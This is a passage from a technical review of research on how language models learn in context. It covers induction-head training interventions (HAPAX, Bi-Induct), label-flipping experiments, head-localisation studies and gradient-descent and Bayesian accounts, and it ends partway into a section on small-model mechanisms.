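The second test favours HAPAX, just as the standard one favours models that copy, so the 22.1% and 15.1% do not show that HAPAX makes models better at in-context learning. Excluding the answer makes every label in the prompt wrong for the query, and HAPAX trains models not to repeat what followed an earlier colon. The problem is clearest in the sentiment task, where the only labels are "positive" and "negative", so excluding the right one leaves five examples that all have the other. A model that infers the task from such a prompt has little reason to give a label it has never seen there, whereas a model that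 avoids repetition would do well. The larger HAPAX model gave the missing label 86.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model.

Tasks in which nearly every query has its own answer are more informative, because the exclusion makes no difference to them. The billion-parameter HAPAX model was 78.2% accurate at putting verbs into the past tense and 76.6% accurate at forming plurals, compared with 55.3% and 63.9% for the ordinary model. Avoiding earlier answers may help a little here too, but it can't produce the right past tense. So a model with much weaker copying learned to do these tasks at least as well as the ordinary one. On translation, both models did too poorly for the comparison to mean much.

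The standard test also shows that the HAPAX model does worse on some tasks. On the three tasks with whole sentences or passages (news topics, commonsense questions and sentiment), accuracy fell from 39.2% to 9.4%. The right label is usually among the examples in these tasks, and the HAPAX model has learned to avoid repeating it. Among the extractive tasks with a significant difference, the HAPAX model did worse on all but one. For choosing the first of three items, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.1%. These results are good evidence that such tasks need copying, but weaker evidence about induction heads, because HAPAX discourages a repeated continuation whichever mechanism produces it.

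A stricter version of HAPAX also excludes near-repetitions from the loss, such as "National" with and without a space before it. In all, it excludes 52.5% of tokens and lowers random-token copying by 89%. Accuracy on the abstractive tasks also fell, to 10.9% on the standard test and 12.8% with the answer excluded. Şahin and colleagues suspect that this version removes too much useful training signal. That is plausible, but the fall could also mean that abstractive learning needs a certain minimum of copying. The random-masking control can't separate these explanations because it was matched only to the milder version. However, the strict model was about as good as the ordinary one at naming capitals (29.1% and 29.6%) and better at translation (7.9% and 4.3%), which is evidence against the need for a minimum of copying.

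FV heads still formed under HAPAX, and removing them hurt performance on abstractive tasks more than removing heads with high prefix-matching scores did. This counts against the strong form of Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture, that FV heads can develop only after a sudden rise of induction heads. A weaker form is still possible, because the few induction heads that remained might have been enough for FV heads to start developing.

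The results also don't establish how an ordinary model learns abstractive tasks. Removing the two strongest previous-token heads cut the ordinary model's accuracy to almost zero, while the HAPAX model lost less. The two models may therefore have reached similar accuracy in different ways. HAPAX shows that a model can learn abstractive tasks without much copying, but copying may still help an ordinary model learn them.

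Most of these results come from one training run per method and model size. Şahin and colleagues repeated the billion-parameter model runs with two other random seeds, different hardware and a different number format. The main patterns held, though these runs weren't exact replications.

### What the token-loss difference measures

In the two additional ordinary runs, the token-loss difference peaked at step 1,600, about 3.4 billion tokens into training, which is within the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. But accuracy on abstractive tasks, with the answer excluded, stayed below 3% until step 3,000, or about 6.3 billion tokens. The HAPAX runs began to improve on these tasks at the same time, although they never went through the jump. So models don't learn abstractive tasks at the jump, and the jump doesn't seem to be a precondition for learning them.

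The HAPAX models' few-shot accuracy improved even as their token-loss difference eventually fell below zero, meaning that they predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. This drop is partly built into the method, because later tokens have more earlier text to repeat and HAPAX trains models against predicting repetitions.

Şahin and colleagues ran a fairer test on the ordinary model. They recalculated its token-loss difference using only samples in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The sudden jump disappeared, and the measure rose gradually, much as it did in the HAPAX model. They conclude that the usual token-loss difference mainly reflects copying.

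The selection of samples may exaggerate this result. It keeps cases where an induction head would be wrong, such as predicting "Dursley" after "Mrs" when "Mrs Potter" first appears, and discards those where it would be right. Harmful copying could therefore hide some other improvement in the ordinary model. But if most of the jump came from a general ability to use context, some of it should still appear at these positions.

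This weakens the case that Olsson and colleagues made for large models, because most of it relied on the token-loss difference. If that measure mostly tracks copying, tying it to induction heads mainly shows that copying heads improve copying. Copying still contributes substantially to prediction, since almost a third of the training tokens completed a repeated pair. If in-context learning means predicting text better with more context, induction heads deserve a lot of credit for it, but these results don't show that they deserve the same credit for abstractive tasks.

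Chen and colleagues found a link between induction heads and in-context learning when they altered the training data of small models, but the same question of measurement applies. If a measure of in-context learning mostly reflects copying, it will rise and fall with induction heads whether or not they help with anything else. The changes to the data also mostly affected how fast the heads formed. By the end of training, models with influential samples added and models with them removed had similar prefix-matching scores.

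### Extra practice at copying

Training can also encourage induction heads. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) changed how much certain tokens counted in training 3-million-parameter models. Reducing the tokens' weight almost entirely prevented induction heads. Increasing it made the heads form earlier and more strongly, and models often ended up with three of them instead of one or two. The experiment was designed to control a circuit and did not test whether more induction heads improve in-context learning.

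Sabry and Belz did test this, in models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Their method, Bi-Induct, inserts short snippets into ordinary training text. A forward snippet consists of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again, so an induction head can predict the second half. A backward snippet repeats the tokens in reverse order. A third version mixes the two. At the start of training, the chance of a snippet before each natural passage is 50%, and it falls steadily to zero by the end:

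m(t) = 0.5 · (1 − t/T)

where t is the number of natural tokens so far and T is the total budget. All models of a given size used the same amount of compute, so the snippets took the place of some natural text.

On 14 standard benchmarks, the snippets made little difference. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text averaged 24.2%, and the others scored between 23.6% and 24.3%. But these benchmarks were unlikely to reveal an effect, because many of the scores were close to chance and using one example instead of three barely changed them.

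Sabry and Belz also used 19 simpler tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, with ten examples each. In the smaller models, accuracy was low (between about 4% and 10%) and the snippets had no consistent benefit. At a billion parameters, they did harm:

| Training text | Accuracy | Change after removing induction heads | Change after removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 20.0% | −19.5% | −4.0% |
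| With forward snippets | 15.2% | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| With backward snippets | 14.7% | −12.9% | +0.7% |
| With both | 14.9% | −8.7% | −4.0% |

The changes are relative to each model's accuracy, so removing induction heads lowered the naturally trained model's accuracy from 20.0% to about 16.1%. At all three sizes, the naturally trained model lost the largest fraction of its accuracy.

### Present and needed

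Sabry and Belz use these results to distinguish a mechanism that is present from one that is "load-bearing". An induction head is present if it attends to the right place on repeated random tokens, and load-bearing if the model performs worse without it. They suggest that early snippets bring several copying heads into use, some of which remain as backups after the snippets stop.

The distinction is sound, and it applies to any study that counts heads or compares their scores, but the experiment supports it less clearly than the abstract implies. According to the abstract, Bi-Induct reliably increases induction activity. In the two smaller sizes, the models with snippets did have slightly more heads with a positive induction score, in somewhat earlier layers. But at a billion parameters, the naturally trained model had 12 such heads, compared with six in the model with forward snippets, and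 its early peaks were higher. This was the only size with a clear difference in few-shot accuracy, and the naturally trained model was the more accurate one, so the result doesn't show a stronger mechanism failing to help.

The naturally trained model may also have done better because it saw more natural text. It predicted held-out text better at every size. Its induction heads don't explain the gap, since with them removed it still scored about 16.1%, higher than every intact model trained on snippets. The timing of the snippets could also matter. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that giving more weight to induction data at the right stage of training speeds up the formation of induction heads, but doing so at the wrong stage can delay it. Bi-Induct uses most of its snippets early, which may be too soon for them to help.

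The ablations also have limits. Sabry and Belz aimed to remove the top 2% of heads in each layer, with a minimum of one. None of their models has more than 24 heads in a layer, so they removed exactly one from every layer, or about 4% to 8% of all heads. Some of these were probably poor induction heads that merely had the highest score in their layer. Unlike Yin and Steinhardt, Sabry and Belz also didn't exclude FV heads, so part of the damage may come from heads that scored high as both induction and FV heads.

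In both HAPAX and Bi-Induct, the strength of induction heads was a poor guide to few-shot ability. HAPAX made the heads much weaker without a general loss on abstractive tasks, and having slightly more of them brought no reliable gain in the smaller Bi-Induct models. The studies differ on how much models need these heads. Şahin and colleagues found that abstractive learning can develop without many of them, while Sabry and Belz found that naturally trained models perform worse when they lose them.

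Both findings can be true, because the first is about what a model needs in order to learn and the second is about what it uses afterwards. The tasks also differ, though ten of Sabry and Belz's 19 ask the model to select an item from a list in the prompt, and HAPAX did badly on extractive tasks of this kind. Extra practice at copying didn't help even with these, which is still surprising. The model trained with forward snippets scored 52.4% at choosing the first of three items, compared with 69.4% for the naturally trained model. Perhaps the hard part is working out *which* item to copy, and random snippets provide no practice at that.

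A different way of encouraging copying had better results. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a component at the output that can point to any earlier token and copy it directly:

p(v) = (1 − λ) · p_ordinary(v) + λ · p_copy(v)

Here v is a possible next token and λ is the weight the model learns to give to copying. On a test with repeated random tokens, 1.7-billion-parameter models with the new component had four induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, yet they copied better. The version with ordinary attention scored 28.3% on the few-shot tasks of LongBench, a set of tests with long prompts, compared with 20.7% without the new component.

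A model can therefore copy more with fewer induction heads, so the number of heads may be a poor measure of how much copying contributes. The few-shot gain doesn't isolate the contribution of copying either, because the models with the new component also became better at predicting tokens they did not copy. Godey and Artzi trace most of the benefit to a clearer training signal for the rest of the network.

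## Changing the labels in the prompt to separate recognising a task from learning it

Researchers can also change the labels of the examples in a prompt without changing the model. If the model's answers change, it was using information in the labels. The test takes little compute and works even on commercial models whose internals outsiders can't see. Since 2022, it has supplied much of the evidence on whether models learn tasks from their prompts or only recognise tasks they already know.

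### One prompt with four sets of labels

| Text | Correct | Random | Flipped | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The room smelled of damp and the lift was broken | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| We laughed all the way home | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| My parcel arrived crushed and two weeks late | negative | negative | positive | bar |
| The children adored the puppet show | positive | negative | negative | foo |
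| I want my money back | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| *Answer from training alone* | negative | negative | negative | a guess |
| *Answer from the pairs alone* | negative | no clear rule | positive | bar |

With correct labels, a model answers "negative" whether it recognises the task as sentiment analysis and relies on its training, or works out the rule from the pairs of texts and labels. The other columns distinguish the two methods.

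Random labels break the link between each text and its label but keep the label words, the kind of text and the layout. If the examples still help, something other than the pairing must be responsible. Flipped labels contradict what the model learned in training, so each answer shows whether the model followed the examples or its training. Arbitrary labels remove the hint that the label words give about the task, so a model that doesn't use the pairs can only guess.

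### Random labels and the claim that models only recognise tasks

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. When the labels were always wrong, GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit of having examples in multiple choice, but its classification score fell by nearly 10 points.

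Changing other parts of the prompt often lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text. When the prompt contained only texts or only labels, performance was about the same as with no examples, or worse.

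If wrong labels do almost no harm, it is easy to conclude that in-context learning is only task recognition. The argument is that models don't use the pairing of inputs with labels, so they can't be learning a mapping from it. Min and colleagues partly supported this conclusion. They wrote that, on a strict definition of learning, their findings suggest that models "do not learn new tasks at test time", but that models do learn in a broader sense, by adapting to the texts, labels and format in the prompt. They also suggested that in-context learning may fail on tasks whose mapping a model has not already picked up in training, a prediction others could test.

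The small harm done by random labels is weaker evidence than it seems that models don't use the pairing. When the labels are correct, the pairs and the model's training favour the same answer, so a model could use both and lose little when one of them disappears. Ablation has the same problem when backup heads compensate for the head that was removed. Random labels also contain no competing rule, so a model that can learn from pairs might fall back on its training. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), for example, two models with a little over a billion parameters gained only marginally from correct labels but did significantly worse when every label was wrong.

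Some of the losses were small because the models had little accuracy to lose. In classification, three of the six models were often no better than guessing when they predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues tested the largest model, GPT-3, on only six of the datasets. They also warn that averages hide large differences. In the most extreme case, GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on sentences from financial news. They did establish that, on familiar tasks in the models of the time, much of the benefit of examples came from something other than correctly pairing inputs with labels.

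### Arbitrary labels and larger models

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turned the distinction between recognition and learning into an experiment. They define task recognition as whatever a model can do without knowing which label belongs to which text:

p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

Here x is the query, y is its label, and the xᵢ and yᵢ are the texts and labels of the examples. The left side depends on the pairs, while the right side depends only on the collection of texts and the collection of labels. If the two sides are equal, the pairing makes no difference.

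They used accuracy with random labels to measure recognition and accuracy with arbitrary labels, such as numbers, to measure learning. Even a number can hint at a class ("0" suggests "negative"), so they randomly reassigned the numbers to classes for every prompt. They also removed any description of the task. They tested three families of models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets.

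Accuracy with random labels hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. With eight randomly labelled examples, the smallest GPT-3 model was already about 10 points better than guessing. With arbitrary labels, small models did poorly however many examples they had, while large models kept improving as the number of examples increased. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones. The trend with arbitrary labels was flatter for harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

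This limits the earlier claim to small models and short prompts. Large enough models, given enough examples, can use a pairing they did not learn in training. Pan and colleagues also conclude that recognition doesn't improve with size, but that is less certain. If a larger model relies more on the pairs, random pairs should also hurt its performance more, which could hide an improvement in recognition.

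Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found a similar trend using 16 examples per class. When "foo" and "bar" replaced the natural labels, small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. The model size needed to beat chance depended on the task. Even small models beat chance on sentiment, but in judging whether one text implied another, PaLM (a Google model) was at chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and above it only with 540 billion.

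### Flipped labels

Wei and colleagues also flipped a growing fraction of the labels in six two-class tasks and scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would score badly. When they flipped all the labels, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have lowered it to 9.7%, so the actual drop was 84% of the drop from a full reversal. Smaller models barely changed their answers.

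This is stronger evidence than results with arbitrary labels, because the model had to go against the ordinary meaning of "positive" and "negative". It is less clear that model size explains the difference. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to chance. Wei and colleagues count the model as "small" for this reason, which makes it circular to conclude that small models fail. OpenAI had also not published the size of text-davinci-002. The PaLM models make a better comparison because they differ only in size, and their accuracy fell as low as 31%.

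Flipped labels are also an imperfect measure of learning. Instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions) made the smallest PaLM model 9.6% better when the labels were "foo" and "bar". Yet no instruction-tuned PaLM model scored below chance when the labels were flipped. The tuned models were better at learning a mapping but less likely to follow one that contradicted the label words. A failure to flip may therefore reflect a strong tendency to rely on the label words' usual meanings rather than an inability to learn.

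Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, draws a much stronger conclusion from eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The paper claims that a few examples can't override the meaning of labels at these sizes, based on a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero across thousands of predictions. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. The two labels are always different, so the rate would be zero for any model, even one that followed every flipped example.

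In his tests on film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 90.4% of the time without examples, so only about 10% of its answers agreed with the flipped labels. After eight flipped examples, 52.6% did. The examples had cancelled the model's preference without replacing it, much as in the largest GPT-3 model. Eight examples may be too few, since accuracy on sentiment tasks fell by 5 to 10 points after one flipped example and by more than 40 after eight. His prompts also described the task in words, and six of his eight models were instruction-tuned, both of which should make the labels' ordinary meanings harder to override.

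Other recent results are also evidence against a fixed limit. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model came to follow flipped labels for financial sentiment, but needed substantially more examples than to adopt a persona. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, every model learned flipped versions of tasks such as detecting hate speech, including the two with just over a billion parameters and state-space models, which carry information forward in a running summary instead of using attention. Training still affects how well models do this, though. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, even with the most examples tested.

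### Using the pairs and learning something new

Whether a model uses the pairing of texts and labels is a separate question from whether the mapping it ends up with is new to it. Pan and colleagues count a model as learning if it uses the pairs, but it may need them just to recognise a familiar task. GPT-J had already learned relations such as antonyms and capitals in training, but it did much worse when Todd and colleagues shuffled the labels, because it needed the correct pairs to identify the relation.

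In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) chose two tasks that models can't do without examples. One is inferring a hidden arithmetic operation, and the other is learning invented words, for instance that "blimontar glemorax" means "red hat". The researchers then corrupted one example, so that its answer might come from multiplication while the rest came from addition. In four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, this lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58 points in the arithmetic task. Accuracy still fell when seven of eight examples were correct.

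So one corrupted example can hurt performance more here than a whole set of random labels did in the tests by Min and colleagues. The models and tasks differ, but the most likely reason is that training gave the models no information about which operation to use. When the corrupted example turned a right answer into a wrong one in Qwen3-4B, the new answer used the corrupted operation 81% of the time. Even quite small models therefore follow the example pairs closely when they have no other source for the answer.

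It is harder to say whether the models learn anything new. Multiplication is familiar to them, so a model choosing between it and addition is arguably recognising an operation. Arbitrary labels raise a similar doubt, because "foo" may be a new name for a category the model learned in training, such as pleasant sentences. Pan and colleagues concede that mapping patterns in the examples back to known concepts could count as an "advanced form" of task recognition. If recognition includes finding a known concept and attaching a new word to it, few of these experiments could show learning.

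A task with numbers comes closer to isolating learning. Wei and colleagues gave models lists of 16 random integers, each labelled "foo" or "bar" according to a hidden linear rule. No familiar category separates the two groups, so the model has to get the boundary from the examples. The largest model in OpenAI's Codex family beat guessing by 19%, while smaller ones managed at most 9%. This is hard to describe as recognising a known task, unless giving each list the same label as similar lists counts as one. But the success is modest compared with the same models' performance on sentiment.

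### Looking for separate components

These experiments can show which information affects a model's answers, but not which components use it. A model that answers "bar" correctly must have something that reads the pairs, but fuzzy induction heads, function vectors, something like gradient descent, and retrieval could each do that. A difference in behaviour also doesn't imply different components, since the same heads might serve both recognition and learning. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during training, and that models with more competition tended to be worse in-context learners. That could happen with separate components, or with shared ones that can't do both jobs well.

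Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the components directly in six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They scored every attention head by what it writes at the last token:

recognition score = ‖P a‖

learning score = average over wrong labels y′ of a · (u_right − u_y′), divided by the recognition score

Here a is the head's output, and u_y is the vector whose dot product with the residual stream gives the logit of label y. P projects a onto the span of all the label vectors. A head that raises the logits of "positive" and "negative" equally can get a high recognition score, but its learning score is zero.

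They then removed the top 3% of heads by each score in Llama-3-8B and averaged the results over seven classification datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that used an allowed label fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10%, but accuracy fell by about 30%, to roughly the level of guessing among the labels. So the model has partly separate heads for answering with one of the labels and for picking the right one. Some of this was likely because the scoring selects recognition heads for writing in the direction of the labels. But the result wasn't guaranteed, since a simpler scoring method failed to find heads whose removal left the model guessing among the labels.

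It is doubtful that the label experiments revealed this same split. In those experiments, recognising sentiment analysis includes using knowledge from training to call a complaint "negative". Yang and colleagues define recognition as identifying the set of labels, and credit the choice between them to learning, even when the model could make that choice from its training alone. Their learning heads attend mostly to the query and comparatively little to the examples' labels. This pattern fits heads that judge a review's sentiment at least as well as it fits heads that learn a mapping.

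The order of the heads is also odd if the names are taken literally, because the model would learn a task before recognising it. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the top learning heads are on average at layer 17 and the top recognition heads at layer 26. Yang and colleagues explain that they mean something narrower, namely that the model first separates the right label from the wrong ones and later raises all the labels above unrelated words. This is a reasonable account of how the model forms its output, but "recognition" then overstates what the second step does.

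They also combined ablation with changes to the prompt, potentially a much better test. When they replaced the labels with numbers, removing the learning heads still hurt performance, which suggests that these heads help with mappings beyond the usual label words. But in the sentiment tasks, "negative" always became 0 and "positive" always became 1, which matches the bias that Pan and colleagues had taken care to avoid. Removing the recognition heads had little effect with number labels, although the model still had to infer that the answers were numbers. Some other component must have done that, so the recognition heads can't be responsible for recognising label sets in general.

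When Yang and colleagues flipped the labels in the prompt, removing the learning heads raised accuracy, as they had predicted. This test could have settled what the heads do, but their description doesn't make clear whether they scored the answers against the original labels or the flipped ones. If they used the original labels, the heads had been helping the model follow the examples in the prompt, but if they used the flipped labels, the heads had instead been keeping the model to what it learned in training.

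They also found that induction heads overlap much more with recognition heads than with learning heads, and concluded that induction heads mainly help a model to recognise the labels. However, they identified induction heads by their attention to the labels in worked examples, instead of testing them on repeated random tokens. Heads that attend to labels are likely to output labels, so some overlap is unsurprising. They also built task vectors from each group of heads. In classification, the vectors from recognition heads brought most models close to few-shot accuracy, while those from learning heads were less effective. A task vector can therefore score well on classification mainly by making the model answer with one of the labels, while the model's existing knowledge determines which one.

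*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) proposes a different division, between the type of task (a "schema", such as matching names with sports) and the particular pairs (a "binding", such as Tim with basketball). Kim copied the output of late MLP layers from a prompt about food into one about sports, and the model's probabilities shifted towards foods in every trial. Copying the whole residual stream from a prompt in which Tim plays basketball into one in which he plays tennis made the model answer "basketball" 62% of the time.

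Kim calls this a double dissociation, which normally means that each of two interventions affects a different ability and spares the other. These two don't do that, because the second transplant copies the whole residual stream. It therefore moves the schema along with the binding and, at layer 22 of 24, probably much of the finished answer too. The 100% and 62% aren't comparable either, because the first counts any shift towards a category and the second counts only exact answers. The analysis of why bindings fail uses only 11 errors, and the paper contradicts itself on whether strong prior knowledge makes success more or less likely.

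Jiao and colleagues avoided the problem of prior knowledge by studying tasks where the examples are the only guide. When one example in the prompt was corrupted, probes could read both the right and the wrong operation from the model's middle layers, which is unsurprising because both were in the prompt. A clear preference in the output appeared only in late layers. More usefully, they identified early and middle heads that attend too much to certain positions, and late heads that reduce their support for the right answer when an example is corrupt. Removing a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10%. The heads evidently affect how a model weighs conflicting examples, but the model already knew whichever operation it chose.

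## Small models and theory, from gradient descent to competing circuits

Researchers can't easily be sure that a task is new to a language model, because its training text is too large to check for everything that resembles the task. Some avoid this problem by training small transformers on invented data. They then know every task the model has seen, and they can often calculate the best possible prediction and compare the model with known algorithms. These experiments give clearer answers than experiments on language models, but only about small models trained on invented data.

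### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, computes how the loss would change with each weight, then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In the gradient-descent view of in-context learning, a transformer's activations represent a smaller model, and its layers train that model on the examples in the prompt.

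Researchers usually test this view on linear regression. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), each prompt uses a new random vector w of 20 numbers. The prompt lists random inputs x with their outputs w · x, and the transformer must predict the output for one more input. Since w is new each time, the model can't succeed by recognising a function from its training.

The simplest version of the account comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Take a linear model that predicts Wx, and let its loss on N examples be

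L(W) = (1/2N) · Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

One gradient step of size η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) · Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

If W starts at zero, the terms Wxᵢ vanish, and the prediction for a query x after the step is

ΔW x = (η/N) · Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

Linear attention leaves out softmax, the function that makes a head's attention weights sum to one, and multiplies each value by the raw match score:

output = Σᵢ valueᵢ (keyᵢ · query)

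With xᵢ as the key, x as the query and (η/N)yᵢ as the value, the two expressions are identical. (The published construction also covers a W that doesn't start at zero, and it carries a minus sign that the output layer reverses.)

For example, suppose the hidden rule is y = 2x, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3, and η is 0.2. The gradient step gives W = 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1, so the prediction is 3. The attention layer computes 0.1 × (2×(1×3) + 4×(2×3)), which is also 3. The right answer is 6, so one step goes halfway. The layer also subtracts from each example's label the part that the new W already explains, which lets a second layer take another step:

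| | Implied W | First label | Second label | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| After one layer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After two layers | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

The first step of gradient descent is also a form of retrieval, because it adds up the stored labels, each weighted by how well its input matches the query. Evidence that a model takes a single gradient step from zero weights is therefore equally evidence that it looks up labels by similarity. The two accounts differ only in later steps, when layers work on the errors that earlier layers left.

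### What trained models do on regression

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist, so Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. Its predictions almost exactly matched one gradient step with the best step size, even on inputs outside the training range. After a correction for scale, the trained weights also matched the construction, and a layer with weights halfway between the two did equally well. These weight comparisons are much better evidence than matching predictions, since different algorithms can give the same predictions. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a later proof by Ahn and colleagues that the optimal solution is a single "preconditioned" gradient step, which uses a larger step size in some directions than in others.

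The match with gradient descent became looser as the models became more realistic. Models with several layers performed better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step, but for a five-layer model the researchers had to tune ten extra parameters, and a match is weaker evidence when the algorithm is more adjustable. Models with softmax attention and other standard parts agreed less closely with the construction than models with linear attention did.

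The basic construction also requires each token to contain both an input and its label. When von Oswald and colleagues put inputs and labels in separate tokens, a two-layer model learned to merge neighbouring tokens in its first layer, then matched one gradient step instead of two. An induction circuit also joins neighbouring tokens before it looks for a match. The researchers suggest that induction heads may be a special case of in-context gradient descent, though one could just as well call the gradient step a soft kind of induction.

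In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) found that the best description of a transformer's in-context learning depends on the model's size, even for linear regression. They compared trained transformers with several textbook algorithms on problems with eight-dimensional inputs. A one-layer model was closest to a single gradient step, though still not close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, which favours small weights. Those with eight or more layers matched ordinary least squares, the exact best fit. When there were too few examples to determine the function, a 16-layer model's solution was even the same one that least squares gives, out of the many possible.

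A model that matches least squares could get there by taking many gradient steps or by updating an exact solution one example at a time. Akyürek and colleagues proved that transformers can implement the steps of both procedures. Their probes recovered the least-squares weights from around layer 12, and from around layer 7 they recovered a quantity that both procedures compute first. These results suggest that the model calculates something like a solution internally, but they can't distinguish between the two procedures.

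### From possible to actual

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent on the examples in a prompt from the claim that ordinary training on text produces such weights. The constructions prove the first claim. The regression experiments go a little further, but those models were trained only on regression prompts, whereas language models acquire in-context learning from ordinary text. *Learning without training* (2025) calls implicit gradient descent a "prominent hypothesis" and notes that research on it in standard transformers has mostly used prompts made of input-output pairs.

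Shen and colleagues' arguments from the weights are not very convincing. In a model the size of the smallest Llama, the construction's key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, and the real ones have far fewer. But von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that their construction isn't unique, because only certain products of matrices have to match it. So the key and query matrices could each be full of non-zero numbers and still have the right product.

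A better argument is that gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result whatever their order, while a language model's predictions can change. Shen and colleagues confirmed this by giving a 7-billion-parameter Llama the same eight news examples in ten different orders. Its predictions also varied more than those of models fine-tuned with two variants of gradient descent that can depend on order. This rules out exact equivalence, although a model could still run a rough version of gradient descent that gives examples in some positions more weight.

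Shen and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples. Fine-tuning on eight news examples gave only 42% accuracy, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order. However, the theory concerns a small model represented in the activations, whereas fine-tuning changes the network's own weights. They tried to get closer to the theory by fine-tuning only one layer's value matrix, but acknowledge that they couldn't search every part of the network that might serve as the small model.

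They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis, which seems fair given the evidence they had. Researchers who later traced a circuit in pretrained models found no gradient-like step. So gradient descent explains almost all of in-context regression in one-layer linear models, but nobody has shown that it explains any in-context learning in language models. Although their title omits this qualification, von Oswald and colleagues expected their linear models to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

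### The Bayesian account

The task-recognition view also has a mathematical version. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that most documents have a consistent theme or format, which they call a concept. A model that predicts text well has to infer the concept from what it has read so far. It can then do the same with a prompt:

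p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

In words, the model considers what would come next under each concept and weights each answer by how probable the prompt makes that concept.

One of their prompts gives two examples, that Albert Einstein was German and that Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the only possible concepts are nationalities and occupations, and that the model starts with equal odds on each. If each example is nine times as likely under nationalities, the two examples make the odds 81 to 1 in favor of nationalities, and "Polish" becomes far more likely than "a physicist".

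Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this works even though a list of unrelated people looks unlike an ordinary document. They also trained small models on text from five artificial concepts, each a random process for producing tokens. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt, except when the training text came from a single concept or the prompts came from five concepts the models hadn't seen. In-context learning in these models was therefore only task recognition.

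The formula itself is much broader than task recognition. If the concepts include every possible linear function, the same equation describes learning a new function from examples. When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to their regression problems, the transformer's predictions closely followed the best Bayesian estimate,

ŵ = (XᵀX + (σ²/τ²)I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X and y contain the inputs and outputs, σ² is the variance of the noise and τ² is the variance of the true weights. This is impressive, but the Bayesian estimate is by definition the one with the lowest expected error. Any model that learns such a task nearly perfectly will look Bayesian, whatever happens inside it. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, recurrent networks, which have no attention heads at all, did better than transformers.

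The Bayesian account is harder to apply to language models because nobody knows the set of concepts involved or their prior probabilities. Testing for the martingale property doesn't require this knowledge. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's predictions should not change on average as examples drawn from those predictions are added. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work from the same year in which language models violated this property, and other work that finds their behaviour consistent with Bayesian learning. A violation rules out exact Bayesian inference but not an approximation. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, lists several extensions of the account, including one in which transformers imitate a Bayesian predictor even on kinds of functions that were not in their training.

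### Four strategies in one small model

The models trained on five concepts could only recognise tasks, while those trained on an endless supply of regression problems could learn new ones. The variety of training tasks might explain the difference. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) varied that variety directly in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*.

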